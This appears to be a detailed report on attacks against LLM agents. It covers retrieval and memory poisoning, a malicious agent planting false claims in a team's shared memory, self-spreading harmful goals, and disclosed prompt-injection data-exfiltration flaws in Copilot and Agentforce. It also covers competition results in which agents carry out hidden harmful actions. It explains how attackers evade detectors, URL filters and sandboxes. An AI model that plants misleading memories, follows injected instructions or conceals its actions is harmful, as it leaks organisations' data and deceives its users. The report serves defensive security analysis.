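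CleanBase wrongly flagged just under 2% of harmless documents on average, but the rate on HotpotQA was 4%, or about 209,000 documents. This hardly affected the answers, which Jin and colleagues attribute to other documents containing the same information. Such errors may do more harm in a company's store. Successive versions of a contract, or project reports written from one template, could easily look like a suspicious cluster, and one of them might be the only copy of something important. Having somebody review flagged documents would be safer than deleting them automatically.

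Adaptive attackers, who change the attack to suit the defence, also did better. When the simulated attacker knew how CleanBase worked but not its settings, and made the planted texts less alike, CleanBase missed 20% of them on average and the attack succeeded 20% of the time. When the attacker knew everything about both CleanBase and the retrieval system, CleanBase missed 96% of the planted texts and the attack succeeded 37% of the time, almost the same as with no defence. However, on most databases, making the texts less alike lowered the attack's success rate even without CleanBase.

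An attacker can also avoid detection by planting only one or two documents, too few to form the group of three that CleanBase needs to detect them. On a database of financial questions, planting two texts instead of five reduced the success rate of a PoisonedRAG attack from 42% to 29% without a defence, and CleanBase did not reduce it further. Chang and colleagues' attacks needed only one document.

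## Can manipulation persist and spread through shared memory?

An agent's long-term memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, differs from a wiki because the agent writes much of it. An attacker who cannot edit this memory may therefore still be able to influence what the agent saves there.

Some saved notes are facts (a client's site office closes at four) or preferences (the managing director wants one-page summaries). Others are summaries of long conversations, or records of past tasks with the steps or code that worked. If a team shares one memory, the agent can use what it learned from one person to help another, but one bad entry can mislead everyone on the team.

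### The life of one entry

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases. Suppose a supplier emails the engineering firm and falsely claims that the firm has agreed to pay within seven days instead of the usual 30.

1. **Write.** A project manager asks the assistant to summarise the email thread. The assistant saves a note that the supplier's payment terms are seven days.
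2. **Store.** The memory software merges this note with others into a profile of the supplier, and drops the detail that the claim came from the supplier.
3. **Retrieve.** Two months later, a finance officer asks the assistant to schedule the month's payments, and the software retrieves the profile.
4. **Act.** The assistant schedules the payment for seven days.
5. **Share.** The assistant saves a record of the completed task. Another team's agent later uses it as an example of how to pay this supplier.
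6. **Forget.** Somebody notices the error and deletes the profile. The task record still gives seven days.

Nothing harmful happens in the session with the email, and the email is no longer in the context when the assistant schedules the payment. Lin and colleagues point out that a check on a single session cannot cover both ends of such a chain.

The attacker may need very little access. Lin and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary questions to the agent, and eTAMP, which works through a web page the agent visits. An attack succeeds only if the planted entry gets through every phase, so success rates depend heavily on the phase from which researchers start counting. InjecMEM, another attack, succeeded in 76.6% of the cases in which the software retrieved the planted entry, but in only 35.6% of all cases.

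### How an entry loses its origin

An agent can save a tentative claim as a fact. In PASB, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues describe, a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers test the agent in a new one. The saved notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

An agent can also save an entry without the conditions under which it is true. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database user who tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this and applies it to a question from a colleague who means the calendar year. The researchers wrote 34 such conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, otherwise completed correctly. The conventions changed the results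 in 60% and 71% of runs on two clinical databases, and in 57% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace. On one of the databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers given without an error message.

Yang and colleagues chose conventions and tasks that would clash, so these rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. But they show that shared memory can mislead people without an attacker, which will make deliberate poisoning harder to tell from an honest mistake.

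An attacker can exploit the same loss of information about a claim's origin. According to Lin and colleagues, Louck (2026) studies how an outside claim can come to look authoritative. The agent may summarise the claim in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or the attacker may plant several entries that seem to confirm one another.

### A malicious member of a successful team

The record of a successful task looks like particularly good evidence. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) tested whether one malicious agent in a team could exploit this. The agent could take part in discussions like any other member, but could not write to the memory directly, edit records, control retrieval or change the other agents' instructions.

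Three agents answered multiple-choice questions as a team. Each answered alone, then read the other two answers and revised its own. The majority's choice became the team's answer. In the basic version of the memory, the software saved the whole discussion whenever the team's answer was correct. Before each new question, it showed all three agents the three most similar past discussions.

In each test, the team worked through ten questions and then a target question. The researchers told the malicious agent the target question in advance and gave it a wrong answer to promote, but did not tell it the right one. During three of the first ten questions, the agent tried to help the team answer correctly while adding a false claim relevant to the target question. If the team answered correctly, the software saved the discussion, including the false claim.

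Ahn and Chang took 100 target questions from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which requires reasoning in many subjects; TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; and MedMCQA, which contains medical entrance exam questions. They ran the main experiments on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. For comparison, they tried two existing attacks that take place only during the target question. In MAC Attack, the malicious agent argues for the wrong answer, and in AutoTransform, it introduces subtle errors.

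The table gives attack success rates with the basic memory. Each rate is the share of questions on which the team switched to the attacker's answer, out of those it answered correctly without an attack.

| What the malicious agent does | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the wrong answer (MAC Attack) | 2.4% | 18.1% | 9.0% |
| Introduces subtle errors (AutoTransform) | 3.6% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
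| States the false claim directly, with nothing in memory | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Plants the claim in memory, then takes no part in the target question | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Plants the claim in memory, then refers to it during the target question | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The same claim was much more effective in memory than in the discussion. Some agents worked out the right answer and then rejected it. One agent correctly calculated a price of $4,210.78 but chose $4,738.42 because the saved record supported that figure.

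Ahn and Chang attribute the difference to credibility, since the claim now appears as part of the team's own successful experience. This is plausible, but timing may also have mattered. The agents saw the saved records before their first answers, but saw the direct claim only after answering once. A planted claim could also appear in more than one record. Isolating the effect of credibility would require showing the agents the same text at the same point without presenting it as a past success.

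The overall success rate is the product of three rates: how often the software stored a planted record, how often it retrieved one that had been stored, and how often the team gave the attacker's answer after a planted record was retrieved. For MMLU-Pro this gives 0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380 = 0.325. With the basic memory, storage and retrieval nearly always worked, and the overall rate depended mostly on how often the team resisted the planted answer. Resistance was much stronger on MMLU-Pro, where agents could often work out the answer again for themselves.

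The researchers also tested G-Memory, an existing system that organises past tasks and shows agents a smaller selection of them. It reduced the attack's success rate to 22.2% on MMLU-Pro, 34.2% on TruthfulQA and 39.5% on MedMCQA, largely because it retrieved a planted record only 51–58% of the time.

A model that is harder to persuade in discussion may not be harder to mislead through memory. On Gemma4-31B, an open model, stating the claim directly worked on at most 7.6% of questions. Planting it in memory and then referring to it worked on 88–93% of questions with the basic memory and 49–53% with G-Memory.

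Ahn and Chang then had another model, gpt-5.4-mini, audit the discussions for suspicious behaviour. They counted an attack as stopped if the auditor flagged the target discussion or any of the three discussions in which the agent had tried to plant the claim. With the basic memory, auditing reduced the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA and from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA. With G-Memory, the rates fell to 7.4%, 17.7% and 27.6% respectively.

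This way of counting favours the auditor, because the team has already given its answer by the time the auditor reads the target discussion. On MedMCQA with the basic memory, the auditor flagged an earlier discussion in only 3% of tests, so it would rarely have kept the claim out of later use. It also read discussions only from tests with an attack, so the study does not measure how often it would wrongly flag an honest team's discussion.

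The attack would probably be harder in a company. Each memory held at most ten records, and the basic system retrieved three of them. Even if the malicious agent had picked its three earlier questions at random, there would have been a 71% chance that at least one was among the three most similar to the target. That chance would be much lower in a store with thousands of records, and an attacker would seldom know a future question so precisely.

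### Spread between agents

Manipulation can also spread through messages between agents. Lin and colleagues describe a simulation by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which a manipulation spread through random chats between pairs of agents, in populations of up to a million. In ComPromptMized, another group built messages that copied themselves from one email assistant to the next, with each assistant sending them to its contacts.

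In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave agents harmful goals and found that the agents could pass them on to later agents through memory. Agents with no memory tool could pass them on through files, but did so less often.

All of these results come from simulations or test systems. Das and colleagues also mention a real case from July 2026, in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations left notes in a package registry that later agents read and built on. No outside attacker planted those notes. Some companies have planted entries in people's assistants, but this does not show that an entry can spread from one assistant to others.

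Conditions in Gu and colleagues' simulation were close to ideal for spread, because every agent ran the same model and partners changed at random. An organisation's agents usually have fewer contacts and more varied jobs. The experiments are good evidence that these routes exist, but the engineering firm cannot use them to estimate how fast anything would spread along those routes.

### Leakage between users of one memory

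Pooled memory can also expose private information without any manipulation. If the firm keeps everyone's entries together and retrieves them by similarity alone, a junior engineer's question about pay might bring back a note that the assistant saved for the managing director.

According to Lin and colleagues, *MemLeak* (Mudgal et al., 2026) traced leaks between users to this kind of pooled retrieval. In experiments with synthetic users, any one of three measures blocked the leak: dividing the store by user, filtering entries by their recorded owner, or checking who owned the retrieved entries before using them. These measures are fairly simple, so an organisation has little excuse for omitting all three.

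If each user has a separate memory, the assistant cannot use what it learned from one colleague to help another. Separate memories also do not protect a user from a false entry in their own memory. Many organisations will want a common memory with different access rules for different people.

*GATEMEM* (2026) is a benchmark for this arrangement. It consists of 91 simulated histories from medical, office, education and household settings, with an average of 13 people in each, and 2,218 test questions. Its overall score is

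U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

where U is the share of legitimate requests that the agent answers properly, A is the share of access tests it fails, and F is the share of deletion tests it fails. A hypothetical agent with U = 0.9, A = 0.2 and F = 0.2 would score only 0.58.

No method did well on all three measures. Putting the full history in the context often gave the best score but used many tokens, while methods that retrieved selected entries still leaked unauthorised or deleted information. In these tests, the model received the access rules as text and had to apply them itself. Having the software apply them first, as in MemLeak, is safer because the model never receives the forbidden entry.

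### Reviewing entries before saving them

Yang and colleagues tried having a model rewrite each entry before the software saved it, to remove conventions that applied only to one user. If the model could not do this safely, the software saved nothing. The share of affected runs fell from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the clinical databases. Entries for the databases included code, and the model left the convention in the code even when it removed it from the text.

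Review is much weaker against false statements that contain no instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added such statements to the memory in LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term conversational memory. They made up 1.2% of the entries, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. An automatic screen rejected none of the 360 false statements, although it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test. Karunanidhi tested a system from their own company, which makes the unflattering result more convincing.

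The screen could not identify which statements were false. A well-informed person could catch some of them, but checking every note would take much of the time the assistant saves. The engineering firm might reserve human review for entries that could cost it money or affect safety, such as payment terms and load limits.

### Recording where entries came from

If the software records each entry's source, it can prefer entries from trusted ones. Karunanidhi's system ranked entries by a weighted sum:

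score = w × similarity + v × trust

Here w and v are the weights, and trust depends on the channel the entry came through. With the default weights, a trusted entry could overcome a similarity disadvantage of at most 0.175. The false statements had gained 0.32 in similarity because their wording resembled the questions, so the defence made no measurable difference.

Karunanidhi then gave trust more weight. Untrusted entries lost 0.245 from their score, while similarity could contribute at most 0.45, so an untrusted entry had to be about 0.54 more similar than a trusted one to outrank it (0.245 / 0.45). In a collection where most untrusted content was harmless, the heavier weighting raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But in a collection where the evidence needed to answer the questions came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded all of that evidence for all 120 questions,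 and accuracy fell to 4%.

The engineering firm would face the same problem, because much of what it needs to know arrives in emails from clients. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the results can be untrusted entries, instead of lowering their scores, but has not built this.

Other systems use provenance to judge the agent that wrote an entry. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that lowers an agent's trust score when, for example, the agent contradicts established entries. In one test, an agent that behaved well and then turned malicious ended with a score of 0.25, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system blocks an agent from writing. This is weak evidence, because the system's own developer ran the tests on synthetic data. An insider that keeps helping the team succeed, like the one in Ahn and Chang's experiment, might also keep a good score.

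A label on the whole record would not have exposed that insider either, because the record did come from a successful task. Ahn and Chang therefore recommend checking individual contributions before reuse. Systems also have to keep the label when they summarise or merge records. If the supplier's profile had kept a note that the seven-day terms came from the supplier's own email, the finance officer would have had a reason to check the contract.

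### Expiry and undo

Expiry limits how long a false entry can do harm, but there is little direct evidence on how well it works. Lin and colleagues warn that keeping entries according to how recently or how often the agent uses them may preserve poisoned ones and discard legitimate ones. In the supplier example, every monthly payment would use the false terms and so keep them in memory. A fixed expiry date would avoid this, but it would also delete true facts that rarely change.

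Undoing the damage requires either restoring an earlier copy of the memory or removing the bad entry and everything derived from it. Restoring a copy from before the supplier's email would also remove two months of useful notes. It could bring back private information that somebody had since deleted, unless the software repeated those deletions.

Targeted removal can be expensive too. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records every source the model could see when it wrote a summary. If somebody deletes one of those sources, the summary becomes unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns had very different effects depending on how much each summary covered:

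| What each summary covered | Derived memories lost | Answer score (F1) before | Answer score (F1) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

F1 measures how closely answers match the correct ones. The scores date from before the system rebuilt any lost summaries, so some of the damage may be temporary. Even so, an organisation that expects to remove bad entries has a good reason to keep its summaries short.

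Deletion is also incomplete in commercial agents. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five with memory features over about 3,800 sessions. Deleting all of an agent's memories greatly reduced leakage, but all five still revealed some of the deleted information.

Restoring an agent's memory does not reverse what the agent has already done. ChronoMem, which returns an agent's memory to an earlier version, does not cover effects outside the memory. Even if the firm removed every trace of the seven-day terms from the memory, it would still have to ask the supplier for its money back.

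## What flaws have been found in products that organisations use?

Researchers built or configured most of the systems in the experiments above. Security companies have looked for similar weaknesses in commercial products, and they usually tell the vendor before they publish. Two of the flaws they found, EchoLeak and SalesBleed, would have let an outsider take an organisation's private data without an account there.

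### EchoLeak: one email to a Copilot user

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one of its users an email. They spent about three months working out how Copilot was built, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

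The attacker could send the email from any address, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. The attack took effect only when the recipient later asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant. The retrieval step then put the email into the context beside the organisation's own documents, and the email's instructions steered the answer. The answer contained an image address with private data in it, and the recipient's software sent that data out when it tried to load the image.

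Aim called the attack "zero-click", but that does not mean it was certain to work. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Aim did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked. The researchers got Copilot to select the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate.

Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and team chats. If the managing director of the engineering firm had asked about a contract, the contract could have leaked when Copilot answered. One question would probably not have exposed the whole mailbox, because Copilot retrieves only part of it at a time.

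Four safeguards failed:

- A classifier that looks for injected instructions in incoming content
- A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers
- A content security policy, which is a list of the sites from which the user's browser may load images
- The references that tell the user which documents an answer is based on

In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) conclude that the technical safeguards gave way under "modest adversarial pressure". Three months of work by specialists seems more than modest, but it would have been needed only once, and an attacker could then have used the result against many organisations.

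Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix a flaw of this kind. He said the delay was partly because the flaw was so new that Microsoft had trouble finding the right teams. Aim knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack in the meantime. It published its findings on 11 June.

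Nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak. Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected, and Aim knew of no victims. Microsoft runs the servers, so it was in a good position to check, but in the statement that Goldman quotes, it did not explain how it had checked. Victims would probably not have noticed anything, because Copilot left the email out of its references.

EchoLeak's reputation as the first attack of its kind is debatable. Zenity, another security company, traces data theft through images back to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent. Zenity also says its chief technology officer showed a zero-click compromise of Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024. Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak's main contribution was probably to show that such an attack could get through several safeguards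 at once in a product many companies relied on.

### SalesBleed: one entry in a web form

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce product lets organisations run agents on those records. Many Salesforce customers have a Web-to-Lead form on their public website. When a visitor fills in the form, the software saves the text as a new record of a potential customer, called a lead.

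Zenity's researchers found that an attacker could take control of an agent by planting text in this form (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). The attacker submitted the form, and when an agent later processed the record as part of its ordinary work, the planted text made it look up other records and send some of their contents out. The attacker never logged in, and no employee had to click on anything.

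In its demonstration, Zenity extracted company names and deal sizes. It could have extracted any data the agent's search tool could access, which in a typical installation includes customer accounts and contacts.

Salesforce's Trusted URLs safeguard, which was meant to remove links to unapproved addresses from the agent's output, failed. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, Salesforce finished repairing the control on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. Poireault doesn't mention any exploitation by real attackers, or any search for it.

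Salesforce had relied on the same control to fix an earlier flaw. In September 2025 Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack that began with the same kind of form and had a severity score of 9.4. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce responded by enforcing Trusted URLs and securing an expired web domain that attackers could have used. Three months before ForcedLeak was published, Gruss had named Agentforce as a likely place for a flaw like EchoLeak. Ravia told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

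Salesforce could limit what strangers may type into the form, but a field for describing what a customer needs has to allow ordinary sentences.

### Five more findings

Capsule Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found the flaws ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and PipeLeak in Agentforce (CSO Online, *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks*, 2026). PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) concerns an agent that carries out tasks across Microsoft 365 with the user's permissions. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) reports a flaw that the data security company Varonis found in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test on an agent that Tenable built for the purpose.

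STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists Microsoft's ratings of ShareLeak, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* relays Microsoft's notice on SearchLeak. The news site Claw Times reports Salesforce's later response to PipeLeak.

| Finding | Where the content entered | Data within reach | Safeguard that failed | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
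| ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) | A field in a SharePoint form | Customers' names, addresses and phone numbers | A safety mechanism that flagged the behaviour but did not stop the data from leaving | Microsoft patched its own service in January 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| PipeLeak | A public lead form | Lead records, in bulk | Human approval of emails, which was optional | Salesforce made approval the default for email actions | None reported |
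| Copilot Cowork file leak | A file of instructions (a "skill") that the user found online and uploaded | Files the user could open in SharePoint and OneDrive | The approval step for sending messages, which did not cover every message | PromptArmor reports none, and suggests that administrators restrict downloads | None reported |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | A link that the user clicked | Emails, security codes, meetings and files | The clean-up of Copilot's output, and the content security policy | Microsoft fixed its own service | None reported |
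| Tenable's test | Prompts typed by the person using the agent | Bookings and card details of invented customers | Written instructions telling the agent how to behave | The agent's builder has to narrow its access | Not applicable |

Sources conflict over the patch for ShareLeak. Claw Times reports that it did not fully prevent data from leaving. CSO Online does not mention a failed patch. It says that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged suspicious behaviour but the data still got out. Claw Times may have mistaken this failure of the original safeguards for a failure of the patch, so its claim needs better support.

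SearchLeak differs from the others because the attacker puts the manipulative text in a link instead of a shared store. Copilot then treats that text as the user's own request. Only people who click are at risk, as with an ordinary deceptive link, but one click could expose anything the victim's account can open.

PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork succeeded in all five trials, but five trials are too few to show that it almost always works. An attack that works 55% of the time would also succeed five times in a row in about one set of trials in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). All five trials also used the same planted text, which took up five lines of an 81-line file. The attack still worked when PromptArmor switched from automatic model selection to Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models in use. The agent then leaked more documents because it searched for them more thoroughly.

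Tenable built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, gave it access to every customer's reservation and instructed it in writing to behave responsibly. A user who supplied other people's reservation numbers got their card details. The agent's permission to edit bookings also covered the price, so a user could reduce a $1,000 trip to $0. The test shows what a careless builder could create, and is little evidence of a hidden flaw in Copilot Studio. Better instructions might have made this harder, but the reliable remedy is an agent that can open only the current customer's booking and cannot change prices.

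Severity scores are a poor way to compare these cases. ShareLeak scored 7.5 and SearchLeak, as Dark Reading notes, 6.5, yet Microsoft labelled both critical. PipeLeak did not get a catalogue number, although Capsule considered it critical. Microsoft publicly describes EchoLeak and SearchLeak in nearly identical terms, in effect as command injections that could let an attacker disclose information over a network. A security team could not tell from those descriptions that one attack began with an unsolicited email and the other with a click.

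### How much weight the reports can bear

Microsoft and Salesforce confirmed or fixed most of these flaws, which is strong evidence that they were real. It is much harder to say how common such flaws are, because the people who find them choose which products to attack and seldom publish their failed attempts.

All the products in the table are Microsoft's, except one from Salesforce. This does not show that the two companies' agents are less safe than others, because their products hold valuable business data and so flaws in them attract attention. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that in August 2025 Zenity also presented attacks on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the programming tool Cursor.

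Many of the people who find these flaws also sell security products. Ravia's report on EchoLeak recommends Aim's guardrails, and Tenable's ends with a link to its product for securing AI. Gruss told Goldman that "every Fortune 500 I know is terrified" of deploying agents. That may be true of those companies, but people who talk to a security vendor are likely to be more worried than most.

Security researchers at Zenity showed that an email could make an AI agent send back customer data. They attacked their own replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, so the result is good evidence about the design but doesn't show that McKinsey's own agent ever leaked anything. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the demonstration "sobering", despite its general suspicion of security researchers' announcements because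 so many are overhyped.

A commercial motive casts more doubt on broad claims about danger than on a specific flaw that the vendor has confirmed. It also affects which flaws get published. A dramatic data theft helps sell a product more than a planted page that makes an assistant slightly wrong about payment terms, which may be one reason nearly all the named flaws involve data theft.

AI incident databases can make demonstrations look like real breaches. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, covers ShareLeak and PipeLeak. Its AI-generated text describes the flaws as "exploited in practice" and classifies them as direct harm. But Microsoft rated ShareLeak "not exploited", and the only known data thefts were Capsule's own tests, so the entry is not evidence that real attackers have used these flaws.

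### Fixes that block the way out

The thefts of real business data that these flaws made possible all required Willison's three conditions: untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. The last is usually the easiest for a vendor to remove.

Salesforce's fixes follow this pattern closely. It restricted links after ForcedLeak, required approval for emails after PipeLeak, and repaired the link restriction after SalesBleed. Microsoft has published less about its repairs. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak it also acted on untrusted outside content, by removing some links and images before Copilot reads it and reportedly by letting organisations keep outside communications out of Copilot's context in certain situations.

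It is worth blocking the routes by which data leaves, because engineers can test whether a program blocks a given address, whereas nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in a document. Blocking one step can also stop a whole attack. Taler explains that SearchLeak needed all three of the weaknesses it exploited. Two were kinds of web bug that security engineers had known about for years, so ordinary web security can prevent some attacks on agents without any improvement in the models.

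But an agent tends to have several ways to send data out, and blocking one doesn't make the model harder to manipulate. PipeLeak sent data by email a few months after Salesforce had restricted links. The content security policy that failed in EchoLeak failed again in SearchLeak a year later. Copilot Cowork had a second flaw, in the sealed environment (sandbox) meant to stop the agent's code from contacting outside servers. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* says that an attacker could keep issuing commands after the user pressed the stop button.

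Gruss argues that a lasting fix needs agents that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, either in the model or in the software around it. Ravia proposes a similar rule, that an email from outside should not be able to make the model draw on internal data. Reddy and Gujral suggest answering from internal sources by default and including outside content only when the user asks for it. They ran no experiments, so their table of which defences would stop which steps of EchoLeak is based on reasoning alone.

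Vendors seem to be repairing flaws faster, although four cases are too few to establish a trend and some repairs may have been harder than others. EchoLeak took about five months to fix, by Gruss's count. By Claw Times' dates, Microsoft patched ShareLeak 52 days after Capsule reported it and closed the Cowork sandbox flaw in 56 days. Salesforce took less than three months to fix SalesBleed. Even 52 days is a long time for an organisation to be exposed without knowing it.

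### Who is responsible for the fix?

Salesforce accepted that PipeLeak involved prompt injection, but called how the data got out "configuration-specific". Customers could already require a person to approve an agent's actions. In Salesforce's defence, only the customer knows which emails its agent needs to send, and a firm that lets an agent send emails without approval has accepted some risk.

Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that the real fault was an insecure default. The argument about the default is much stronger, because few customers setting up an agent to handle leads can be expected to know that a stranger's form entry could make it email out the whole list. Manual approval need not defeat the agent's purpose, since a firm could require it for outgoing email and still let the agent search, summarise and update records on its own.

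Salesforce later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and, Claw Times reports, made human confirmation the default for email actions. This largely addressed Capsule's objection, even if the two companies describe the original problem differently.

Infosecurity Magazine reported on 9 February 2026 that Anthropic had declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect its desktop assistant to other software. There is a reasonable general case for declining such a fix, whatever Anthropic's own reasons. The user chooses which extensions to install and what they may do, and the vendor cannot foresee every combination. Blocking risky combinations would also block useful ones.

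The opposing argument is that users cannot foresee the combinations either. Someone who installs one extension to read a calendar and another to run programs may not realise that text in the calendar could influence what the second extension does. The vendor designed the system that connects them and is better placed to warn the user or ask for confirmation.

Anthropic faced a similar complaint about Claude Cowork, its general-purpose agent. Two days after the company released it as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that an attacker could take a user's files, and blamed a weakness that it described as known but unresolved. This account comes only from PromptArmor, which discovered the flaw. If it is accurate, the argument about users' choices is weaker, because users cannot fix a weakness in the vendor's own environment by changing their settings.

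PromptArmor distinguishes between bugs and risky designs. It presented the Microsoft Copilot Cowork file leak as a consequence of letting one agent act across many connected systems, each of which worked as intended. It therefore published its findings to warn users about the risk they were accepting. That leaves organisations to protect themselves. Blocking downloads from a SharePoint site would stop the agent from producing the links that leaked, but staff could no longer print the site's files or open them in Word or Excel.

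A flaw with a catalogue number has a public record that security teams can search, but a risky setting may appear only in a product's documentation or a researcher's blog. Counting catalogue numbers will therefore miss cases like PipeLeak and the Cowork file leak. An organisation choosing an agent would learn more by asking the vendor which outgoing actions need approval by default, and whether any messages are exempt.

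## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

People who report a flaw in a product usually show that an attack can work but seldom say how many attempts failed, which is needed to calculate a success rate. The best data come from public competitions, where people attack AI agents and the organisers record every attempt.

The security company Gray Swan has run two large competitions of this kind. The first, Agent Red Teaming, took place in 2025. It covered only agents that use tools, and it counted attacks as successful even if the user would have noticed them. The benchmark based on it soon became too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, no longer reports results on the benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

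### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second competition, in which 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

In each scenario, a user had given the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled part of one item the agent would read, such as an email, file or web page. Eighteen scenarios involved tools for work such as finance and healthcare, 15 involved programming, and in eight the agent operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The harmful action was always closely related to the task. In one scenario, the user asked which emails were urgent, and the attacker wanted the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

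No model resisted every attack. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The organisers left four early scenarios out of the final results. Of the remaining 37, participants succeeded at least once in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 against Opus 4.5.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily have been chance. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more.

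The competition organisers' co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, and staff of the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. The organisers did hide the models' names from participants, which makes it less likely that a company's reputation affected the results.

### What counted as a success

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was always whether the reply hid the attack and its effects, and the reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. Seven scenarios used only the check on the action, and two used only the check on the reply.

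Concealment matters because people tend to read only the agent's final reply. A log of tool calls may record what the agent did, but it is often too long to read. An attack can still do plenty of damage without being hidden. For example, the engineering firm's assistant might pay a false invoice and mention the payment only after the money has gone.

The headline rates therefore understate how often the agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid the action in 24% of cases, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

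The success rate also depends heavily on whether the denominator is all attempts or only those submitted for judging. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it. They submitted about 68,000 attempts, of which 13% succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how hard the models were to attack, because participants would mostly have submitted attempts that looked promising.

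### Is it really an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single-turn attack. The attackers could see the whole conversation before they wrote anything, and knew exactly which tool call they needed the agent to make. An outsider who emails the engineering firm would normally know neither. The firm's assistant also might not retrieve the email, whereas the agent in the competition always read the planted text.

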